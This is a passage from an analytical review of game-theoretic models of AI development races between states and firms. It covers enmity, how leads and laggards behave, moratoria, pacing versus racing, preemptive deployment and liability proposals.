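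The states also have less reason to be careful. Part of a state's safety effort now protects the outcome in which its rival wins, which is worth only 1 − e to it. When nobody knows any capabilities, each state's safety level is its previous level, before the cap at 1, multiplied by

1 − e(1 − γ).

With µ = 1.44, an enmity of 0.9 and no luck, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 cuts safety from 0.80 to 0.44 and raises the risk of disaster from 20 to 56 percent. If enmity were zero, the multiplier would be 1, because a state would value a safe success equally whoever achieved it. Emery-Xu and colleagues also simulate public information at m = 5 and m = 10 and find that the risk rises steadily as the loser's share grows.

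When information is private and enmity is lower, weak states may become more careful, since their precautions matter even when they lose. Moderately capable states then become the most dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a condition under which every state of below-average capability takes full precautions, but if there is any enmity, the condition requires γ to be below 0.5. A γ that low would make the loser more important than the winner, which their model excludes.

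A weighted average is only one way to count a loser's mistakes towards the risk of disaster. If two developers each have a safety level of 0.9, their average is 0.9 whatever the weights. But if both run their systems and the failures are independent, the chance that neither causes a disaster is 0.81. Gan's model is closer to the second calculation, because a catastrophe that starts at any laboratory destroys every laboratory's stake. These models differ in who can cause a disaster as well as in who suffers from it.

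| Model | Who can cause a disaster | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|
| The 2013 model and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* | The winner | Everyone |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues, with γ below 1 | The winner and the loser | Everyone |
| Gan | Any laboratory | Every laboratory |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Whichever firm is ahead | Both firms |
| *To regulate or not* | Any developer that skips safety procedures | That developer |

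In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a trailing laboratory adds no danger of its own until it takes the lead, although its progress may push the leader to go faster. In Gan's model, a laboratory can cause a catastrophe from any position in the race.

### Who should receive help with safety

In a summary of their research, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager recommend shifting attention from low-capability to high-capability developers if developers that lose the race can cause disasters. For example, they suggest sharing safety knowledge with the leader so that it has less reason to neglect its own precautions.

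Such help has the opposite direct effect. Suppose the leader wins 80 percent of the time and a new method raises one state's safety level by 0.1, with everything else unchanged.

| Weight on the winner (γ) | Fall in risk from helping the leader | Fall in risk from helping the laggard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 points | 2 points |
| 0.75 | 6.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 0.5 | 5 points | 5 points |

When only the winner's mistakes can cause disaster, help does the most good if it goes to the likely winner. As the loser's mistakes matter more, the advantage of helping the leader disappears. At γ = 0.5, helping the laggard may even do more good if the laggard has neglected easy precautions.

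The case for helping the leader therefore depends on how both states would respond. Helping the leader is plausible when weak states are already careful and moderately capable ones have become the main danger, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find that pattern only under private information with lower enmity. At an enmity of 0.9 in their simulations, the loser is usually the less careful state. The 2022 draft concludes that regulation may need to account for laggards being more willing to cut corners. The published article suggests sharing technology or offering transfers to keep weak laggards out of the race, and its conclusion doesn't recommend concentrating on the leader. None of the versions includes a variable for safety help, so none tests whether sharing knowledge would make a leader more careful or let it go faster.

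The summary also recommends that developers' capabilities be public knowledge while technological progress is still uncertain. This recommendation agrees with the published article, but it depends on the faulty comparison between private and public information. It also assumes that disclosure reveals only how capable a developer is, but the nuclear scientists of 1939 and 1940 published results that rivals could use. Disclosure may be incomplete if a laboratory keeps its most capable model for internal use.

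Emery-Xu and colleagues "caution against updating too strongly on any specific model (including our own!)". They ask readers to examine or test a model's assumptions against real races. An August 2023 manuscript lists two assumptions that the published conclusion omits: each extra unit of safety reduces performance by the same amount, and states know how well their safety research works. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a risk-averse state unsure whether safety research worked would invest less in it, making the race more dangerous.

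## The leader, the laggard and the gap between them

A common argument for seeking a large lead is that a developer far ahead of its rivals can slow down without being overtaken. This assumes that the leader can use its lead to improve safety, that it will choose to, and that the laggard will not take extra risks to catch up. In the 2013 model with public information, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity and the laggard never wins, so the argument holds. In other models, each assumption can fail, and a modest lead can be more dangerous than no lead.

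### What a lead measures

Fudenberg and Koh define the gap as the difference between the two firms' capabilities. A firm's top speed is one unit of capability per unit of time, so the gap is also the time a rival at full speed needs to catch a leader that has stopped. If the gap is 0.4 and the safety threshold rises at a rate of 0.5, the threshold will rise by 0.2 before the rival catches up. The leader can therefore wait for the threshold to reach its capability without being overtaken only if it is no more than 0.2 above the threshold. A leader far above the threshold is in great danger no matter how long its lead is.

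Other models measure the lead differently. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford and colleagues, the lead is one level of technical knowledge. If a state has a 25 percent chance of moving up a level in each period, the laggard needs four periods on average to reach the leader's present level. Roussel and colleagues combine computing power, research progress and national income into a single number with no unit of time, so their model can't show how many months of safety work a lead would allow.

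A lead also has to last long enough for the leader to use it, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would. By their account, AI companies reach only level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level means withstanding a well-resourced state's highest-priority operations. A rival could close the gap almost at once by stealing the leader's model. It could also train its own system on the leader's outputs, or attack the leader's data centres if it feared domination. They admit that none of this is conclusive, since companies may improve their security. But even a lead that survives these threats may be too short for some safety work, such as passing laws or negotiating with other states.

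### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford and colleagues, models two states that can learn more about a technology while they wait to deploy it. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, both states see the two levels and then simultaneously decide whether to deploy the technology and how powerful a version to use. A state can use any version up to its own level, but the most powerful one it can build is also the riskiest. If nobody wins or causes a disaster, each state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up before the next period. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk.

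A deployment can succeed, cause a disaster or fail. If it fails, the race continues. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 after a disaster, so e (enmity) has the same meaning as in the 2013 model.

Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. Under the settings for one of Stafford and colleagues' charts, a laggard that deploys immediately has a 3 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. If it catches up before deploying, those chances become 13 percent and 1 percent. But it has only a 1 percent chance of catching up in each period, and the leader may win in the meantime. Solving the game with these numbers gives the following chances that the race ends in disaster.

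| Enmity | Does the laggard deploy while behind? | Risk with a gap | Risk in a tie at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | No | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | Yes | 41% | 6.8% |

At an enmity of about 0.8, the laggard starts to accept very poor odds, because losing is then nearly as bad for it as a disaster. The leader deploys the same cautious version at 0.5 and 0.9, so the jump in risk between those levels comes from the laggard. At an enmity of 0.5, a gap is only negligibly safer than a tie with these settings.

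Stafford and colleagues prove a more general result for certain ranges of the other parameters. It depends on e × p, where e is enmity and p is the chance that deploying the level-1 version ends the race, in victory or disaster. A gap is more dangerous than a tie when e × p is high, and a tie is more dangerous when it is lower but still more than twice the disaster risk of a cautious deployment. At or below that threshold, neither carries any risk.

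The last threshold is the level of enmity, e, above which a tied state does better by deploying cautiously than by waiting for full mastery. If two tied states both wait, each loses half the time, so each expects −e/2. If one of them deploys cautiously, it has a chance p of ending the race and avoiding that expected loss, which is worth p × e/2. It also runs a disaster risk of δ (delta), which lowers its expected payoff by δ because a disaster has a payoff of −1. Deploying is therefore worthwhile only if e × p is greater than 2δ. With p = 0.14 and δ = 0.01, enmity must be above about 0.14.

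A laggard is dangerous when it is hostile and still capable enough to have a chance of winning. As a weak laggard improves, it can therefore become more reckless before it becomes more careful.

The leader doesn't always use its advantage to be careful. A disaster caused by the laggard would hurt the leader too, so the leader may deploy a riskier version to end the race first. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, the leader holds back only when it expects both states to deploy cautiously if the laggard catches up. The laggard stays out of the race while its own deployment would carry a disaster risk above about 17 percent, so a safety improvement that brought the risk just below that level would draw it in.

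Stafford and colleagues find the same patterns when a disaster harms only the state that caused it, and when there are more than two states. But where several equilibria exist, they report the least dangerous one, so real states that fail to coordinate could face higher risks. Their model also assumes that staying in the race costs nothing. If research were expensive, a laggard that was far behind might drop out permanently, and they expect corner-cutting would then peak just before it did.

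If a laggard is ready to gamble, other countries could make the race safer by helping it catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard stops competing. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating either as a general rule and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. The gap also affects whether the rivals can make a deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) shows this for deals in which the leader shares discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology.

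Evidence that people behave like these laggards is thin. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* estimates the effect of being behind in rounds that follow safe choices by both players. The effect is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). An opponent's unsafe choice predicted a player's behaviour more reliably than being behind did.

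### A frontrunner and a laggard consider a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues ask when two states would each choose to pause the development of superintelligence. If both make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−lead/σ)),

where σ (sigma) stands for technological uncertainty. This is the contest function that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, with σ equal to one divided by their decisiveness, so σ = 0.1 corresponds to m = 10.

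A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, and one that races has a level of 0.85. By giving up 0.15 of safety, a racer gains 0.15 of performance, which multiplies its odds of beating a pausing rival by exp(0.15/σ), or about 4.5 at σ = 0.1. If a frontrunner with a lead of 0.15 pauses while the laggard races, the two are therefore equally likely to win.

A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, and a disaster is worth −C. W is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. C is the harm from losing control of the system.

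Suppose the states are equally capable, σ is 0.1 and a disaster pays 0. If both pause, each wins half the time and expects 1 − W/2. If only one races, it wins 82 percent of the time and expects

0.82 × 0.85 + 0.18 × (1 − W),

or about 0.88 − 0.18W. Racing alone is better when W is above about 0.39, and Roussel and colleagues' own formula gives the same threshold. So even when a disaster costs no more than total defeat, a state would keep to a mutual pause if losing safely still brought it more than about 61 percent of the value of winning.

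A worse disaster makes pausing more attractive. With W = 1, each of the equal rivals will pause if the other does once C reaches about 1.6, and will pause regardless once C reaches about 8.9. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below 1.6 and a stag hunt between the two values. Roussel and colleagues conclude that self-interest can favour a moratorium if states consider losing control sufficiently worse than losing the race.

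These thresholds also correspond to levels of enmity, which here equals W/(1 + C) because a defeat is W worse than a safe victory and a disaster is 1 + C worse. At σ = 0.1, equal rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma when enmity is above 0.39 and in a stag hunt when it is between 0.10 and 0.39. Below 0.10, they are sure to pause.

A lead reduces what the frontrunner can gain from racing, because it will probably win anyway, and increases what the laggard can gain. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, Roussel and colleagues' formulas give these outcomes for different values of C.

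| Lead | Both race | Both race or both pause | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | Never | Never | Below 3.9 | Above 3.9 |

If C is 2, a small lead rules out a mutual pause, and larger leads then reduce the risk of disaster. Equal rivals can sustain a mutual pause. With a lead of 0.1 they can't, because the laggard would race whatever the frontrunner did and the frontrunner would then race too, which puts the risk at 15 percent. With a lead of 0.2, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races alone. The laggard wins 38 percent of the time, so the risk falls to about 6 percent. With a lead of 0.3, it falls to about 3 percent.

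With these values, the temptation to sprint in Roussel and colleagues' formulas peaks at a lead of about 0.13, where both states race unless C is above 3.1. They write, however, that it peaks when neither state is ahead.

More uncertainty makes a pause easier to sustain, because racing then brings a less reliable advantage. If σ rises to 0.2, the two thresholds for equal rivals fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. One of the states always wins in Roussel and colleagues' equations, so σ measures how much luck affects who wins. They instead interpret it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all.

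The equations also make a moratorium unusually attractive. If two states pause, one still wins, its system is always completely safe, and the delay carries no penalty. If a pause removed only part of the risk, C would have to be higher to justify it. The choice is also all or nothing, so a frontrunner can't use a modest lead to race a little more carefully, as it would in the 2013 model. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding such a middle option.

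They argue that governments increasingly recognise the cost of losing control, citing opinion polls, expert statements and the AI safety institutes founded since 2023. These are evidence of growing concern, but they don't show whether any government's C is closer to 1 or to 9. The 15 percent risk from racing is also a judgement, based on surveys of AI researchers.

### Should the more careful developer build first?

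In the two models above, neither rival is more careful by nature, although a state that knows more can deploy more safely. If one developer is more careful than its rival, everybody is safer if it wins, which seems to give it a reason to race. Suppose only the winner can cause a disaster, each developer is equally likely to win, and the careful developer's system works safely 90 percent of the time and its rival's 60 percent. The overall chance of safety is then 75 percent. If the careful developer raised its chance of winning to 70 percent without becoming less careful, the overall chance would rise to 81 percent.

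*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls the resulting incentive a "saviour premium". It equals the harm from a disaster multiplied by the difference between a developer's own chance of building a safe system and its rival's. If both chances are equal, the harm doesn't affect the decision to deploy first, because the developer would suffer it whoever caused the disaster. A developer that thinks it is safer than its rival hurries more when the potential disaster is worse.

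A small difference in how safe a developer thinks the two systems are can change whether it deploys first. Suppose deployment costs 10, a disaster costs 500 and the developer thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe. If it thinks its rival's system is equally likely to be safe, it will deploy first only if a safe system is worth at least 12.5. That threshold falls to 6.25 if it gives the rival's system a 79 percent chance, and to zero at 78 percent, where it would deploy even a worthless system to keep its rival from going first.

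The premium depends on how safe developers believe they are compared with their rivals. Two rivals can each think they are the safer one, and both will then hurry, though at most one is right. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* names Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI as leaders who have justified moving fast by saying they would be more careful than others. The calculation also assumes that if one developer waits, the other deploys, so it can't show that racing is better than both waiting.

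The argument that democracies should build AGI before authoritarian states do is separate, because it concerns how the winner would use a system it controls. A democracy could still be the less careful builder.

Racing can also lower the careful developer's safety level, when its greater safety was the justification for racing. In the example with a 70 percent chance of winning, the benefit of racing disappears if that level falls from 90 to about 81 percent. If the rival responds by cutting its own level from 60 to 50 percent, the benefit disappears once the careful developer's level falls to about 86 percent.

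Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons to expect such losses. The first is that much safety research is useful only if a developer can stop. Finding that a model has dangerous abilities or hidden objectives has little value if competition forces the developer to release it anyway. Methods for controlling an untrustworthy AI also work only up to a certain level of capability, so a developer relying on them must be able to stay below it.

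The second reason is that racing leaves less time for safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study AI systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. They will probably have made less progress on safety by the time any given level arrives. Competition also encourages developers to assign people and AI systems to capability research rather than safety.

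Supporters of racing reply, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge, that safety researchers need advanced systems, both to study and to use as research assistants. Racing would do little harm to safety progress if that progress depended only on how capable the available systems are, but it reduces safety progress if researchers' time with each system also matters. A developer that wins a lead by racing could recover some of the lost time by slowing down near the end. But if racing shortened a four-year project to two years and produced a six-month lead, the developer would recover only a quarter of the two years it lost.

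This comparison assumes that the developer could have taken four years, but whether it could depends on its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country's decision to race makes its rival more likely to race, so restraint can preserve time for both. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. In one of their payoff tables, a country gets 0 if only its rival races and 1 if both do, so racing would be the better response to a rival that races. But they doubt those payoffs, because a disaster such as human extinction may be much worse than letting the rival win.

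## Going first, waiting and holding back over time

Slowing down preserves time for safety work only if the rival slows down in response, which it can't do in a game with a single decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any moment, so each can slow down, watch the other and speed up again. Their September 2026 paper followed calls that month by Dario Amodei and other heads of AI companies to pace frontier AI development. Fudenberg and Koh wanted to know when profit-maximising firms would do so without government intervention.

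### Racing and pacing

Racing means developing at the full speed of 1, and pausing means developing at a speed of 0. The safety threshold rises at a speed g between 0 and 1, and the hazard stays level or rises as the leading firm moves further above the threshold. A firm's profit rises by α for each unit of its own capability and falls by β for each unit of its rival's, with α larger than β.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level with each other race up to the threshold and then advance at speed g. If they are already slightly above the threshold, they pause until the threshold catches up. If one firm is behind, it races to draw level, and the leader waits or keeps racing, whichever gives the leader the higher payoff.

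The hazard may rise during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give a race from the threshold the same value to the firms as the actual, changing hazard does.

Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, and both firms are on the threshold. If both race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5, because the rival's extra progress cancels half the benefit of its own. Racing is therefore better for both firms if the effective hazard is below 0.5. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more growth, (1 − g)α or 1.0, because the rival's progress still hurts it. The cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem are these two values, 0.5 and 1.0.

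| Effective hazard | Strategies that are equilibria | What two level firms on the threshold prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing | Racing |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing | Pacing |
| Above 1.0 | Pacing | Pacing |

Below 0.5 both firms want to race forever because they expect more profit that way, although disaster is then certain sooner or later. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's example are also very impatient. Their discount rate is 3, so profit one unit of time later (the time a firm at full speed needs to gain one unit of capability) is worth only 5 percent as much as profit today.

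Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a leader on the threshold, 0.1 ahead of its rival. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race too, and the plan is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's present profit. Racing from the start is worth 0.3448, so the leader rejects the slowdown. By the same formulas, the slowdown would be worth about 0.370 if the rival started pacing once it had caught up.

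A long lead makes this leader less willing to hold back. With a constant hazard of 0.9, a leader on the threshold waits for its rival only if its lead is at most about 0.29, and otherwise it races forever. This contradicts the common argument that a developer far ahead has room to slow down. Under the pacing strategy, the laggard races until it is level, so a leader that slows down gives up its whole lead.

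Firms also have to start pacing early. At the same hazard, two firms that are level with each other and already above the threshold will pause only if they are within about 0.06 of it. If they are further above it, they race. At a distance of 0.06, safety takes 0.12 units of time to catch up, and the firms face a 10 percent risk of disaster while they wait, because the systems they have already built remain dangerous.

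These results assume that each firm responds only to current capabilities and the current threshold. If firms can also react to past behaviour, each can threaten to race forever as soon as the other stops pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat sustains permanent pacing exactly when both firms prefer pacing to racing. So two firms that both start at the threshold and see each other's progress immediately never face a prisoner's dilemma over whether to pace. But cooperating firms don't always choose the safest plan. If they are much more patient than in the example, they can earn more by taking turns to develop than by pacing, even though each turn carries some risk of disaster.

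### What faster safety progress changes

When safety advances faster, racing adds less growth, because pacing is already nearly as fast. But racing also becomes less dangerous, and so more attractive, because capability pulls away from safety more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the first effect is at least as strong as the second, so faster safety progress never makes pacing harder to sustain.

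In the example, the hazard is about 6.4 times the distance above the threshold. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the effective hazard falls from 0.90 to 0.62, but the upper cutoff falls further, from 1.0 to 0.6. The effective hazard is then above the cutoff, so racing is no longer an equilibrium.

With a less steep hazard, racing remains an equilibrium however fast safety advances. As g approaches 1, the extra growth and the extra danger from racing shrink towards zero in proportion, so neither comes to outweigh the other. With these values of α, β and the discount rate, racing remains an equilibrium at every g below 1 if the hazard is less than 4 times the distance. Faster safety work would then make pacing possible in more cases, but the firms would still have to trust each other to choose it.

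This limit depends on the hazard starting from zero at the threshold and rising steadily. If the hazard instead jumped to a fixed level as soon as capability passed the threshold, both cutoffs would still fall towards zero as g rose, but the hazard would stay the same. Fast enough safety progress would then rule out the racing strategy. Nobody knows which hazard shape is closer to the truth for AI.

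More patient firms also find pacing easier if the hazard rises during a race, because they give more weight to the dangerous later stages. Firms that pace use all the additional safety progress to develop faster, and their risk stays at zero. In other models, developers speed up enough to offset part or all of a safety gain.

### When rivals see progress late

AI companies use models internally before they release them, so a rival may learn of a new capability only after a delay. In Fudenberg and Koh's extension with hidden capabilities, a firm can race throughout this delay while its rival still believes that both are pacing. The firm gains a lead equal to the delay multiplied by 1 − g, and it keeps that lead even if the rival starts racing once it finds out.

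The longest lag at which pacing survives depends on the hazard. If the hazard is constant above the threshold and the other numbers are unchanged, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give these limits.

| Hazard | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

At a hazard of 0.7 and a lag of 0.3, both firms would earn more if both paced, but each would secretly race if it expected the other to pace. The lag creates this prisoner's dilemma, which would not arise if each firm could promptly see what the other was doing.

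Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an "embedded evaluator" such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Their formulas support this, because a lag in deployment delays both firms' profits equally, so the temptation to cheat comes only from the time a rival takes to notice and respond.

An evaluator would make pacing possible but would not guarantee it. If both firms start level, a firm that expects its rival to race gains nothing by slowing down alone, because the rival would push the frontier just as far above the threshold. Joint racing therefore remains an equilibrium at every lag. The extension also assumes that an AI model is harmless until its developer deploys it, which leaves out accidents inside the laboratory. An evaluator who could prevent some of those accidents would be more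 valuable than the extension implies.

### When a firm cannot start again

In *Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper from July, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider two firms that can never resume development once they stop. Each firm advances at the same fixed speed until it stops. Danger comes only from advancing the frontier, so once both have stopped, they keep earning profits from their existing systems at no further risk.

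In the September paper's profit formula, with α = 2 and β = 1, each firm's profit grows at a rate of 1 when both advance together and at a rate of 2 when it advances alone. If the hazard rises as the frontier advances, firms that could decide together would stop when the hazard reached 1. But if one firm stopped there, the other would carry on until the hazard reached 2. Neither can persuade the other to stop earlier, so both continue to 2.

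At that point, a firm wants to stop if its rival does. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes any further, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and follow. For more general profit formulas, Fudenberg and Koh prove that the final frontier lies between a lower limit, where a monopolist would stop, and an upper limit, where a firm would stop if it always believed, wrongly, that its rival was about to stop. The two limits coincide in the example.

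In these games, a firm has less reason to hold back if its rival can't restart after stopping. In the September game, a firm that has slowed down can threaten to race again, and that threat can keep its rival pacing even when the rival would gain by advancing alone. A firm that has stopped for good can't make that threat. The two games also treat risk differently, so the comparison isn't exact.

Slow detection does more damage when stopping is final. If a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a long random delay, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. With quick enough detection, both always stop eventually, but each wants to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so they overshoot the upper limit. Under some further conditions on profits, the expected overshoot is at most proportional to the average delay.

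Fudenberg and Koh then give each firm a small doubt about its rival, which may be a type that never stops, whatever the danger. They study this in a setting where two firms that trusted each other would both stop immediately. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

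At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can at first discourage a firm from stopping before its rival. A firm that expects to find out quickly whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for confirmation, so it may no longer stop first. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is faster still. Partial transparency could therefore be worse than either secrecy or full transparency. This can't happen in the September paper, where a shorter lag never makes pacing harder.

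### Deploying at an expected loss

Development can continue for years, but the decision to deploy a system may be a single, final step. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, models two players who can each deploy AGI. The first to deploy takes most or all of the prize if the system is safe, and both players suffer equally if it isn't. The system is more likely to be safe if more time is spent on research before deployment.

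The earlier example of the saviour premium had a deployment cost of 10, a disaster cost of 500 and an 80 percent chance of safety. If a safe system is worth 100 to the first player and nothing to the second, the player who deploys expects

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 − 10 = −30.

The other player expects −100, because it faces the same risk of disaster with no chance of the prize. A player sure its rival is about to deploy will therefore deploy first, even though it expects a loss from doing so.

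The expected loss from a disaster, 100, cancels out when going first is compared with going second. The paper calls this the "cancellation effect". As before, going first is better than going second whenever a safe system is worth more than 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only when a safe system is worth more than 137.5. The range between these two values is the "suicide region". If the loss from a disaster were 1,000 instead of 500, the lower limit would stay at 12.5 and the upper limit would rise to 262.5.

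About 18 percent more research time would remove the loss in this example. Under the paper's formula for safety research, that would raise the chance of safety to 85 percent, the level at which the first player breaks even. Each player deploys too early only because it expects the other to do so.

The paper's conclusions depend on that expectation more than it may appear, because the calculation leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. Suppose instead that both players can keep waiting, which is worth 0 to each, and that if both try to deploy, each is equally likely to be first.

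| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if a disaster costs 500 | Payoff if a disaster costs 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Deploy | Wait | −30 | −930 |
| Wait | Deploy | −100 | −1,000 |
| Deploy | Deploy | −65 | −965 |

This is a stag hunt in both columns, and the size of the disaster matters again. If a disaster costs 500, a player should deploy when it thinks its rival is more than 46 percent likely to deploy. If a disaster costs 5,000, that threshold rises to 96 percent. A worse disaster therefore deters deployment unless somebody is certain to deploy anyway.

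*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a player should treat its rival's acceleration as given because the race is already under way. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, countries choose whether to accelerate at all, and restraint is stable if the disaster is bad enough. The two papers differ more over whether the rival can still be stopped than over payoffs. The preemption paper also describes a continuous-time game in which the value of AGI changes randomly, but its two thresholds come from a comparison at a single moment, and it doesn't calculate when either player would deploy.

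The saviour premium leads to what the paper calls the "Saviour's Trap", in which the players who fear a disaster most and trust their rivals least have the strongest reason to hurry. If a player thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 79 percent chance, doubling the loss from a disaster from 500 to 1,000 lowers the value at which it will go first from 6.25 to zero.

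For the same reason, the paper predicts that a "warning shot" (a limited AI disaster) would not slow the race by itself. If people learned from it only that disasters are worse than they had thought, players who considered themselves safer would speed up. But a real accident would probably also change players' estimates of how safe their own systems are. In the example above, a player's saviour premium would turn negative if its confidence in its own system fell from 80 to 78 percent. The paper acknowledges that a warning shot could also lead governments to change the payoffs.

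The paper proposes two such changes. One is to make the deploying player put up collateral, which it forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. To delay deployment until it benefits the two players jointly, the collateral would have to be twice each player's disaster cost, but according to the paper, nobody could post that much for a global catastrophe. The other change is to share the prize with the second player, who would need about 48 percent of the prize in the example with a disaster cost of 500.

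If monitoring shows that a rival is years away from a working system, the leader has time to wait. But if it shows that a rival is about to deploy, the player behind may rush out an unsafe system first. The paper makes this "breakout" argument in words and doesn't derive it from the equations. The argument is plausible if deployment is final and the winner takes everything, because responding after a rival has deployed would be too late.

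### Launching early, or letting the rival find out

A firm that waits may also benefit from a rival's launch, which shows whether that kind of system is safe. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can each launch an AI system now, one period later or never. A safe system earns 1 per period for a firm that has the market to itself. An unsafe system causes a disaster as soon as it is launched. Its owner pays for part of the harm and withdraws the system before the next period.

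A firm that waits can test its system privately. A safe system always passes the tests, but an unsafe one may pass too. If both firms launch in the same period, they share the market and the liability equally. If one launches a period earlier and its system proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market after the other launches.

Even without competition, a firm may launch early because it learns more from a launch than from a test. In a two-period model where both periods count equally and tests catch fewer than half of all unsafe systems, a monopolist either launches at once or gives up, rather than delaying the launch to test.

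Competition gives firms another reason to launch early. Suppose that each system has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, that an unsafe launch costs 1, that tests are perfect and that a first mover keeps 80 percent of the market. An early launch loses 0.10 on average in its first period and reveals nothing that a test wouldn't. The firms would do best together if both waited. The table shows what each firm expects to earn in two cases, one where the risks of the two systems are unrelated and one where they are identical, so that both systems are safe or both are unsafe.

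| Own choice | Rival's choice | Unrelated risks | Identical risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Wait | 0.349 | 0.225 |
| Launch early | Wait | 0.310 | 0.260 |
| Wait | Launch early | 0.288 | 0.090 |
| Launch early | Launch early | 0.299 | 0.175 |

With unrelated risks, a firm prefers to wait if its rival waits and to launch if its rival launches, which makes the game a stag hunt. Choi and colleagues attribute early launches in this case to a fear of missing out. With identical risks, each firm does better by launching early whatever its rival does, but both end up with less than if they had both waited. Increasing only the correlation between the risks turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma at about 0.53.

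A head start is valuable only if the rival's system also turns out to be safe. Both systems are safe 20 percent of the time if their risks are unrelated and 45 percent if their risks are identical. Choi and colleagues think the risks are highly correlated in AI because developers build on similar foundation models. If the first-mover advantage were smaller, with the first mover keeping only 60 percent of the market, both firms would wait at any level of correlation.

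Correlation can also delay launches when tests are imperfect. Suppose tests catch 80 percent of unsafe systems, the first mover keeps 60 percent of the market and each system has a 58 percent chance of being unsafe.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Unrelated risks | Identical risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Wait | 0.223 | 0.106 |
| Launch early | Wait | 0.170 | 0.092 |
| Wait | Launch early | 0.227 | 0.168 |
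| Launch early | Launch early | 0.252 | 0.130 |

The firms would now earn most if both launched early, because they would learn for certain which systems were safe. When the risks are unrelated, both launching early is an equilibrium, but so is both waiting. When the risks are identical, a firm can learn everything about its own system from its rival's launch, so each prefers to let the other take the risk, with the result that neither launches and both earn less.

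If the chance that a system is unsafe is 56 percent instead of 58, and the risks are identical, one firm launches early and the other waits. The firm that waits earns more, 0.176 compared with 0.144. The firms are identical, and the model does not determine which of them goes first.

Choi and colleagues use "insufficient entry" to mean that fewer firms launch early than would maximise the firms' joint profit. This shortfall need not be bad for anyone else. They find that society does best when nobody launches early if a disaster would do great harm to society and both periods count about equally. In that case, each firm's wish to learn from the other's mistakes protects the public, at least for one period.

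Choi and colleagues propose using liability to align the firms' joint interest with society's. The firm responsible for a disaster should pay the total harm divided by the sum of 1 and the consumer benefit per unit of profit. If consumers gain 3 for every 1 of profit and a disaster does harm of 400, the firm should pay 100. This corrects what the firms would choose together, but each may still launch early to get ahead of the other. They therefore also recommend reducing first-mover advantages, encouraging more varied technology and, if those measures fall short, regulating risky launches directly.

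### Reversibility, observation and risk

The four papers reach different conclusions about waiting largely because they make different assumptions about what a firm can undo, what it sees and where the danger comes from.

| Model | What a firm can undo | What it sees of its rival | What creates danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026 | It can pause and resume | Capability, at once or after a lag | Any system above the safety threshold, even during a pause |
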